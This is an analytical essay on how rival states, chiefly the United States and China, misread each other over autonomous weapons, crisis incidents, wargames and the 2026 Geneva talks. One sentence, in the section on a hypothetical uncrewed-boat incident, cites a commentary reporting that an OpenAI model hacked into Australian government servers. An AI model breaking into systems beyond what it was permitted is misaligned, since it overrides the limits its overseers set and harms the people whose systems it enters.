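A call for caution can also look hostile. In September 2026 a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an appeal by Elon Musk and others for AI companies to slow their most advanced work. Musk and the others had also suggested that China's strength in AI might threaten American security. The Chinese news site 中华网 presented the ministry's answer in *外交部驳斥马斯克等人"中国AI威胁论" 应推动开放包容发展* (2026) as a rebuttal of a "China AI threat theory". That reading was accurate, because the appeal did treat China as a possible threat. But if calls for restraint often come with such warnings, Chinese officials may dismiss a sincere call as a tactic.

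### How Americans read China's call for a ban

American analysts have been just as suspicious of Chinese appeals for restraint. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, judged that the appeal was unlikely to stop Beijing building such weapons. She suggested that China might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence.

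Kania had several reasons for doubt. The delegation wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development. China's position paper, released a few days earlier, left out the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. The PLA also has a concept of "legal warfare", which includes using legal arguments to restrain an adversary. A 2011 PLA dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly than the diplomats defined an autonomous one. It required only that the weapon use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

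These are good reasons to think that the ban would have required China to give up little, but they are weaker evidence that China was not worried about the weapons. State B would have acted in much the same way, asking for a ban because it would prefer that neither side field the weapon, while preparing its own weapon in case State A went ahead. Announcing both on the same day would be awkward, but it would not prove that State B was insincere. Kania did not treat China's appeal as purely tactical either. She thought the PLA was unlikely to unleash fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture favours central control and distrusts independent action even by humans.

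Outsiders can also read too much into small changes of wording. Bächle and Bareis compared two versions of a briefing for the US Congress. According to the December 2020 version, the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. By November 2021 the phrase had become "U.S. competitors", which they interpreted as a carefully orchestrated tightening of rhetoric. It could just as well have been a softening, since "competitor" is a less hostile term than "adversary". The briefing also came from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and does not set policy. An intelligence analyst in Beijing could likewise interpret the edit as a hardening of American policy.

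Some Americans take Chinese statements at face value. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official remarks as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate, including a call by President Xi Jinping to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Those remarks concern AI in general. MIRI is also a research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, which gives it reasons to read them generously. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, studied official, military and academic sources in China and found both an active debate on ethics and a strategic use of ambiguity. Beijing's appeals may therefore be both sincere and tactical.

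### Is it more than a security dilemma?

Two Chinese scholars disagree about whether misplaced fear is the main problem. Xiao Qian (2025), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, applied Herz's idea to Chinese and American competition in AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, another of the replies to Sisson. Xiao wrote that no binding treaty governs the technology and that neither government trusts the other's intentions. In Xiao's account, Washington saw Chinese industrial plans as a challenge to its leadership and restricted exports of critical technology on national security grounds, which Beijing took as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao proposes rebuilding basic trust, starting with technical talks about risk and agreement on what each side considers off limits.

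Xiao's account is plausible, but most of its examples concern trade and technology controls. It includes little about what the PLA is building or how the US government views those weapons, so it explains Chinese fears of America better than American fears of China.

Qi Haotian, of Peking University, argued that the rivalry "is not simply a 'security dilemma'" in an essay published by Tsinghua in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In Qi's view, both sides want to use the technology to change the balance in their favour, not merely to preserve the status quo, so each sees the other's deployments as pressure and spends more in response.

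In the two-state example, Qi's argument means that the gain from being ahead is larger, say 6 for both states instead of 2. A and B would then each field the weapon even if they were sure the other would hold back, because 6 is more than either's expected loss from an accident. B would be right to infer that A expects a gain above 5. Exchanging honest estimates of the risk would not stop either state. They would still end at −1 and −5, worse than if neither had fielded the weapon, so both would benefit from a ban. But each would also gain by breaking it, so the ban would need inspections, which are hard to design for software. Reassurance could achieve a good deal if Xiao is right, but much less if Qi is.

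Official statements give Qi some support. The Pentagon wrote that "speed wins", and Beijing plans to turn the PLA into a world-class force by mid-century. But a state can want an advantage without wanting to attack. Herz thought frightened states would accumulate power to escape the power of others, so fear and ambition can lead to the same purchases. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether a state would stop accumulating power once it felt safe. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think states never feel safe enough to stop. If they are right, correcting a misreading would change little.

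Qi's essay is also evidence that some people in China understand American policy. Qi correctly describes the Pentagon's directive and finds the two countries' stated principles "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit", a far kinder reading than Jiang's three months earlier. It is not publicly known whose reading is closer to what Chinese leaders hear from their advisers.

### When the hostile reading is right

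Some states do have hostile aims, and their rivals read them correctly. The usual example is Nazi Germany, whose neighbours had good reason to fear it. Ukraine is likewise not misreading Russia's intent when it sees Russia's V2U drones as hostile, because Russia had invaded years before it fielded them.

The earlier calculation allows for this. If B starts with good reason to put the chance that A is aggressive at 60 per cent, seeing A field the weapon should raise that to 83 per cent, even if B allows a 30 per cent chance that a content A trusts the weapon. Allowing that A may simply trust the weapon would then change B's conclusion very little. If B is too generous about A's motives, it might also hold back when it most needs to catch up.

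Evidence from outside the software can help a rival judge whether a state is planning an attack or merely trusts its drones. A state that merely trusts its drones has no need to move fuel, ammunition and field hospitals to a border. Before February 2022 Russia massed troops around Ukraine, and American officials correctly warned of an invasion that several European governments doubted would come. But a drone attack may need far less preparation than an invasion. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian air bases with drones that it had smuggled close to them in lorries.

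At least one forecast based on suspicion of China has also proved fairly accurate. In March 2026 Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, predicted that Beijing would offer modest concessions on terminology but nothing that fundamentally changed the status quo. In September China accepted a non-binding working definition that was broader than it had wanted, although a sincerely worried but cautious government might have done the same.

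### Mistakes about who is ahead

A government can also misread a rival's progress. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev's boasts helped convince many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles later in the decade. The false estimate was one cause of this buildup, but the armed services and many politicians also wanted the missiles for other reasons.

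The episode shows how a wrong estimate can feed a build-up, but the Americans misjudged numbers rather than Moscow's view of the risk. They were wrong partly because they believed Khrushchev, who meant to deceive them. Satellite photographs helped correct the error within a few years, but they would be of little use against a similar mistake about autonomy.

A milder version of the missile gap may exist in AI today. Zeng (2025) found that Chinese strategic writers admire American leadership in AI, treat it as a major source of anxiety and want to catch up, whereas a popular view in Washington holds that China has already moved ahead. If each side believes it is behind, each has a reason to hurry. American analysts could have learned otherwise from Chinese specialists, who describe their own problems in print, but according to CSET, assessments of Chinese military AI often leave those accounts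 out.

### How much direct evidence is there?

Proving that one government misread another requires knowing what the first concluded and what the second believed. No public case involving autonomous weapons has evidence of both, mainly because governments keep their assessments of rivals secret. Most of the available evidence is speeches and essays by people who had reasons to sound alarmed or reassuring.

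The closest evidence comes from interviews with Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who found that the delegates did not consider their country's definition of autonomous weapons narrow. The delegates thought that weapons with no human oversight might soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The post does not name the researchers, but they are probably Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), whose *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* examines how China understands human control.

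If the delegates were sincere, each side misread the other. American critics saw a definition that would exempt almost every weapon China might want. The delegates were thinking of an uncontrollable American weapon, though the United States is not publicly known to be building one and the Pentagon's directive requires that operators be able to switch a weapon's functions on and off. However, the delegates had an interest in defending their government's proposal, and the quotation does not show how many of them held this view or whether anyone in Beijing shared it.

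No known decision to field an autonomous weapon has been traced to this kind of mistake. The argument for the mechanism rests on the two-state example and on older arms races. There appears to be no public study in which officials from two rival countries estimated the chance of losing control of the same weapon and then guessed the other side's estimate.

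## Can a malfunction be told apart from an attack in a crisis?

A government probably can't tell a malfunction from an attack in the first few hours, because even the weapon's owner may not know the cause. In peacetime a government can take months to work out why a rival has fielded a weapon, but once that weapon has killed somebody, the government must judge quickly whether the rival ordered the attack, lost control of the weapon or was hacked. With so little evidence, it will rely heavily on its existing beliefs about how often such weapons fail.

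### One incident, step by step

Sisson divides a military crisis caused by AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose States A and B disagree about how reliable autonomous weapons are and also have a dispute over a strait. One of A's armed uncrewed boats fires on a patrol ship and kills three of B's sailors.

The cause of a crisis arises in the initiation phase, when nobody can see it yet. Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and natural interference that distorts a signal. A government can also start a crisis by using a weapon on purpose, by accident or through an officer acting without authority. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) warns that autonomous platforms may misinterpret routine actions as hostile. The boat, for example, might have mistaken a sharp turn by the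 patrol ship for the start of an attack.

A's leaders know only that they gave no order. If they think their software hardly ever fails, they will suspect a hack, with B as the obvious culprit. A may then believe that B has attacked it, even though only B's people were killed. A hack can also happen without a government behind it. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), a commentary on the danger of an AI system starting an unwanted war, cites an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers.

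In the action phase, B sees a boat open fire, and from the patrol ship a failure looks the same as a deliberate attack. If the boat had rammed the ship instead, B would have trouble even saying what the boat should have done. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, thinks existing rules either demand precautions that uncrewed vessels cannot take, such as posting lookouts, or cover only vessels with crews.

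B could also mistake a malfunction for an attack because several boats fire at once. Four uncrewed boats running the same program may do so because they share a fault. But B's officers learned their trade on crewed ships, and when four of those open fire together, someone almost certainly ordered it. The officers could therefore take the boats' simultaneous fire as proof of an order.

The effect, three deaths, is the least ambiguous part, but B will still look for a motive behind it. Destroying B's best radar looks more deliberate than hitting a random patrol ship. But the choice of target is also an unreliable clue, because engineers may have programmed the boats to prefer valuable targets.

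If B believes A has lost control, it may want to jam the other boats or destroy the station that directs them. B would see this as defensive, but it could cut the link through which A might have stopped the boats. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where attacking a rival's algorithms could blind the rival and set off an automated "dead hand".

B will learn more from A's conduct than from its apology. A government planning a further attack would be unlikely to order its other boats back to port, because that would leave it less protected during the crisis. But if A trusts its software and suspects that B hacked it, A may send out more boats instead.

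Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical checks that can distinguish a failure from a hostile act. The boat's records might show which it was, but engineers could need days to interpret them, and B would have to trust that A had not edited them. Sharing the records would also show a rival how A's boats choose targets.

### How a belief about failures changes the verdict

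A small calculation shows how much B's assumptions matter. Suppose B thought before the incident that there was a 2 per cent chance that A would order such an attack during this crisis. Suppose also that A always admits a malfunction when one happens, and that if it ordered the attack, it falsely claims a malfunction half the time. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out hackers and disobedient officers.

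| | B thinks the chance of such a malfunction was 1% | B thinks it was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A ordered the attack, before A explains | 67% | 29% |
| Chance that A ordered it, after A claims a malfunction | 50% | 17% |

A state that thinks malfunctions are rare will suspect a deliberate attack, and an apology will only lower its estimate to even odds. If it thinks malfunctions are common, it will probably accept the apology, but one time in six the apology will be a lie. If A knows that B will probably accept an apology, A can attack and blame the software. If B therefore raises its estimate of a deliberate attack from 2 to 10 per cent, A's excuse will leave B at even odds in the second column as well.

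B's pessimism led it to misread A's confidence as aggression in peacetime, but in a crisis it makes B more willing to believe A's apology for a malfunction. The danger is greater if B's boat fires on A's ship, because A thinks such failures are rare and will find B's apology hard to believe.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. But Petrov was judging his own side's equipment, which he knew well, while an officer on B's patrol ship would know far less about A's boat.

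### The Vincennes

Iran faced the same puzzle without any AI in July 1988, after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. American officials said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, but Iran's government called the attack deliberate. Many Iranians found it hard to believe that a warship with such advanced radar could make that mistake. A state that thinks failures are rare would reason the same way.

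The first American explanations made the denial less credible. The Pentagon said that the airliner had been descending towards the ship, outside the commercial air corridor, but the Navy's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. The early account came from the confused crew that had fired, so it could be wrong without anybody in Washington lying. A state whose weapon malfunctions is likely to have the same problem, since its first information may come from the sensors that failed.

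Iran did not widen the war. About two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, perhaps partly because it believed the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side. Iran was also exhausted and losing ground. The case shows that an accident can look deliberate, but it is weak evidence of how states respond, because a stronger state with the same belief might have retaliated.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

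In spring 2026 the United States nearly presented China with a similar problem. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the false claim nearly led American forces to intercept and board the ship.

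*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN story, reports that an analyst in Hawaii put the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public shipping data with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officers who would have questioned a chatbot's answer had less reason to question a report in the usual format. Officials discovered the mistake while aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

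A source told CNN that the error "almost started a war", and Ruberry (2026) repeated the remark in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to focus on this one.

Boarding the ship might not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Washington refused to apologise, and China protested but did not respond with force. Still, an armed boarding in wartime could have killed people. American officials would then have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot was to blame, and Beijing, remembering the Yinhe, would have had a reason to think Washington was looking for an excuse.

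People decided to board and other people stopped them, so this case did not involve an autonomous weapon. Preparing the operation took long enough for somebody to check the report and catch the error.

### What players do in wargames

The best-known wargame on the subject is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND, an American research institution, published in 2020. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, described the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

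In this game, at least, Wong said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The designers had wondered whether anybody would care much if robots destroyed each other, but the fighting went on to kill people, which Wong said changed the game.

Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. A player who switches to automatic fire warns the enemy that any clash may now run out of control. This signal is risky because the player gives up some ability to stop a mistake, and the enemy may not notice the change. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

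One game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would. The designers chose a tense situation and gave every side autonomous weapons, and other players might have behaved differently. An article on War on the Rocks argues that a game played only once or twice is useful partly for showing how its players reach their decisions. RAND called the report exploratory.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The Navy had a new AI system that could defend the whole group, either by itself or with a person approving each shot. Some teams heard that it judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others 95 to 99 per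 cent. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's level of training made a significant difference to the orders the teams recommended.

Whatever the teams advised, the president then switched the system on, and a destroyer linked to it killed Chinese militiamen. The organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. The teams' choices were affected by whether they faced a China that condemned the killings but called for calm, or one that was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Their earlier behaviour also mattered, as teams that had chosen aggressive options before the accident chose them again in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent of teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones. The "aggressive" options included deterrence, defence and gathering foreign intelligence, so these figures are less alarming than they look.

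The finding about accuracy is a reason not to take the calculation above too literally. Experts who were given a failure rate did not visibly use it, so governments might not either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more broadly that psychology and organisational behaviour will matter more than the technology. But the experts in the experiment were advising the weapon's owner and knew that it had malfunctioned, so the experiment did not test whether China would have believed that it was a malfunction.

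A game at the Hoover Institution in autumn 2025 simulated a similar crisis from the Chinese side. Keating (2026), who took part, described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The participants played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A naval commander asked them for permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. Chinese militia had already fired on an American helicopter, without hurting anyone. The players again had to decide how far to trust their own weapon rather than how to interpret an enemy's.

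Two more recent projects are less directly relevant. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, with players acting as a committee of the US National Security Council. The scenario involved AI much more advanced than a naval drone's. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They point out that games with human players are hard to control and push people towards action, which is a reason to doubt the escalation in all these games.

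A game would test the argument much more directly if one team's autonomous weapon attacked another team and the designers varied how often the victims believed such weapons fail. No published game appears to have done this.

### Does machine speed leave time to correct a mistake?

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined two autonomous forces facing each other at close range. Each side would program its weapons to react at once, because weapons that waited might not survive to fire. A false alarm on one side could then start a real battle before anyone could intervene. Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), also worried that fear of losing at machine speed could make leaders more willing to escalate.

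Human supervisors may be too slow to help even if they are watching. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the example of Phalanx to warn that shrinking reaction times could make them a liability.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped drive the Dow Jones index of American shares down by about 9 per cent within minutes. The comparison is useful because the crash could happen without any trading firm wanting it. But the exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, and regulators later added automatic pauses. Two navies have no higher authority to halt the fighting, and the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

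The argument from speed is convincing for the first few minutes of a clash, when many automated weapons are within range of each other, but less so for the decision to go to war, which leaders still make over hours or days. They could use that time to investigate, provided they did not fear losing the rest of their forces if they waited.

### Do lost drones provoke less retaliation?

A common reply to these fears is that governments care less about losing a drone than about losing a crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). In his wargames, national security professionals retaliated less after an enemy shot down a drone than after it shot down a crewed aircraft.

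The clearest real case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby, so Iran also seems to have distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

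Trump had earlier suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" on the Iranian side had made a mistake, while Iran insisted that it had fired deliberately. This reversed the usual pattern, in which the attacker pleads error and the victim suspects intent. The United States may have preferred to believe it was an error because that offered a way to avoid a war. A government's reading of an incident can depend on what it wants to do next as well as on the evidence.

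In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the water. American officials called the flying reckless but thought the collision was probably unintentional. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

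An incident that begins with a drone can still escalate. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that controlled it. Syrian air defences shot down one of the Israeli jets, injuring its crew. Israel responded with much wider strikes on Syrian and Iranian targets, so the fighting grew once people were hurt, as it did in RAND's game.

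Governments have also shown restraint when crews were involved. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, but neither used force. Governments may therefore show restraint after the loss of a drone partly because they want to avoid a war, and not only because no one was aboard.

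These cases support the reply only when the drone is the target. They offer little evidence about what would happen if an autonomous boat killed sailors, which is the more dangerous accident. Incidents could also become more common if states treat the loss of a drone as minor, since a commander who expects little retaliation will be more willing to shoot. RAND concluded from its game that crewed systems may be better for deterrence.

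The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 is a better test of whether a rival will believe a claim of lost control. Beijing said it was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington said it was spying, cancelled a visit to Beijing by the secretary of state, and shot it down. Yet in June President Joe Biden said the balloon had been blown off course and "wasn't supposed to be going where it was". If American officials were right about its purpose, Beijing's lie about that purpose had made its true account of the route harder to believe. The owner of a malfunctioning weapon could easily create the same doubt by admitting the fault but hiding the mission.

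### What Chinese writers fear

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles, mostly by authors linked to the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Scholars affiliated with the air force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others feared that autonomous weapons could push both sides towards "infinite escalation", or that AI might cause an accidental nuclear conflict by making nuclear command systems less reliable. Bresnick works at CSET and probably drew on many of the same articles as CSET's study of Chinese worries about military AI, so the two reviews should not count as independent evidence.

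These fears conflict with older Chinese military theory, which treats a crisis partly as an opportunity. PLA strategists have been fairly confident that they can control a conventional conflict, though less confident about a nuclear one. According to official guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help to achieve political aims. The theory mostly predates military AI and assumes that forces obey their commanders.

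If Chinese leaders shared the scholars' view that such weapons often fail, they might be readier to believe an American apology. But they could believe it and still use the deaths to demand concessions, as the older theory would suggest. Either way, American officials would first have to reach them. China cut military channels after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and it did not answer the American defense secretary's calls during the balloon incident. The two armed forces resumed contact in late 2023, but in 2024 Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises.

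## What have governments agreed, and has it narrowed the differences?

Governments have agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons and on two more years of talks, but not on any new binding limit. The main military powers have disagreed more in votes and at summits since 2023, mostly because the United States has turned against the kind of text it used to support. Smaller steps, such as reporting accidents or agreeing how uncrewed boats should behave near a rival's ships, may have better prospects because they do not depend on anyone inspecting software.

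### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference about every five years. The conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what should follow the expert talks, which produced the working definition in September. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called that text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

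In October, 50 states that support a treaty, including France, Germany, Ireland, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) the same year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Britain did not join them. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia thinks existing law is sufficient and resisted any binding rules.

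Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the main proposal then weakened from draft to draft. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. A new sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary", which is close to the American view.

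On Friday night the majority gave up on a binding "protocol" in stages. It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then one without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

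Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive session was held in private. But *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) also named Russia among the countries slowing the talks.

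By two in the morning the draft no longer committed anyone to a treaty, so fear of a binding text cannot fully explain Russia's objections. Russia may have thought no new prohibition was needed. Delegates also told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Neither explanation is evidence of how likely Russia thinks it is to lose control of its own weapons, because a government would have objected either if it trusted its drones or if it worried about them but worried more about foreign rules.

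### What the new mandate allows

The experts have until 2028 to produce the instrument, and its legal force is undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

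The word "elaborate" matters less than one might expect from the long argument over it. In 2019 the UN General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later this led to a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The new CCW mandate leaves the form of any agreement open, and any of the 128 parties can block it.

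A large majority can bypass a veto by moving to another forum, as Løvold now recommends. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. The same could happen with autonomous weapons in 2028 if the experts write a good text and one government refuses it. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined, probably not including the United States, Russia or Israel. It might still discourage companies in member states from selling the weapons widely, which would benefit countries that worry about militias and cartels getting them. It would do little about a clash between the navies of two states that had not joined.

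Thoni expects the experts to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states could still regulate. China proposed a similar division in 2022. Most governments could accept the division itself because its effect depends on where the line falls. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics in China's proposal would cover no weapon known to exist, while a ban on any weapon that nobody can stop after launch would cover the later versions of Russia's V2U.

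### How countries voted at the United Nations

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes show the balance of opinion more clearly than the CCW does, although its resolutions on this subject are not binding. The table gives three votes on autonomous weapons. The first is a vote of the Assembly's disarmament committee, which has the same members as the full Assembly, from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The other two are votes of the full Assembly, from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

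| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show whether the United States or China changed its vote.

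Support has barely moved in three years, even though the resolutions were fairly modest. In 2024 the Assembly arranged informal talks in New York for the following year, as Klare reported. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

The main change was that the United States, which had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, opposed the one of 2025. It reversed its vote in the same way on a separate resolution about military AI in general. Only North Korea and Russia had opposed that resolution in 2024, according to the United Nations, but in 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. The 2025 version mainly set up informal exchanges in Geneva, which could hardly have constrained the Pentagon. The American reversals followed a change of president and seem to reflect distrust of UN talks more than a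 new estimate of how often weapons fail.

China abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. Poland and Türkiye were also among the seven states that abstained in 2025. Both had practical reasons to keep their options open, since Türkiye exports armed drones and Poland was leaving the landmine convention because of Russia.

### Voluntary texts and who stayed away

The United States prefers a voluntary code to a treaty. It launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and finished it that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its measures resemble those in the Pentagon's directive. Under the declaration, governments should test their systems throughout their service life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train operators to understand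 a system's limits and guard against automation bias. They should also be able to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

An army that did all this would be less likely to repeat the Patriot shootings. But a government that endorses the declaration does not have to show anyone its test results, and the two rivals most likely to misread American weapons have not endorsed it. The declaration may therefore make some weapons safer without making them easier for an opponent to interpret.

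A series of summits on military AI was meant to include both the United States and China. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both countries endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, only the United States endorsed the closing document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither endorsed the declaration. According to Geopolitechs, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it.

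The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, told the A Coruña summit that China would not engage in an AI arms race and would be transparent about its policy. Li also said China would keep applying AI to its armed forces in line with global trends and its security needs. A government that wanted nobody to race but expected others to do so might sincerely make both promises, though an American official could easily take the second as proof that the first was empty.

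In an article translated by Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered reasons for the two refusals. Jin wrote that the United States stayed out to protect its technological lead and its freedom to use the weapons in ambiguous operations. China stayed out, according to Jin, because the principles were vague, might entrench Western dominance and could limit its independent development while it was catching up. Both countries refused, and both wanted room to develop weapons, but Jin called the American motive dominance and the Chinese motive security. One newspaper article doesn't show what Chinese officials think, but it is a clear example of how a rival's refusal can look more hostile than one's own.

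Jin also gave two reasons that applied to both countries. Military AI is so secret that compliance is hard to check, so each side worries that the other will cheat. The declaration's general principles also seemed to offer little protection against specific dangers such as misjudgements in battle. If Jin is right, a longer list of principles would not have persuaded either government to join, but a reliable way to check compliance might have.

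### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The most specific American and Chinese commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use them. Neither leader gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The affirmation was still useful because each government heard the other's leader publicly treat losing control of that decision as unacceptable.

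The commitment is also narrow. It does not mention the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and it leaves out conventional weapons. Its narrow scope proved important a year later, in December 2025, when the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, but China did not.

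Washington had probably not abandoned what Biden said in Lima, though a Chinese official might conclude that it had. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution covers far more equipment than that used in the decision itself, so the United States could oppose it and still never let a machine launch a missile. But an outsider has some grounds for doubt, because the United States had dropped a sentence about nuclear weapons between the first and final versions of its Political Declaration.

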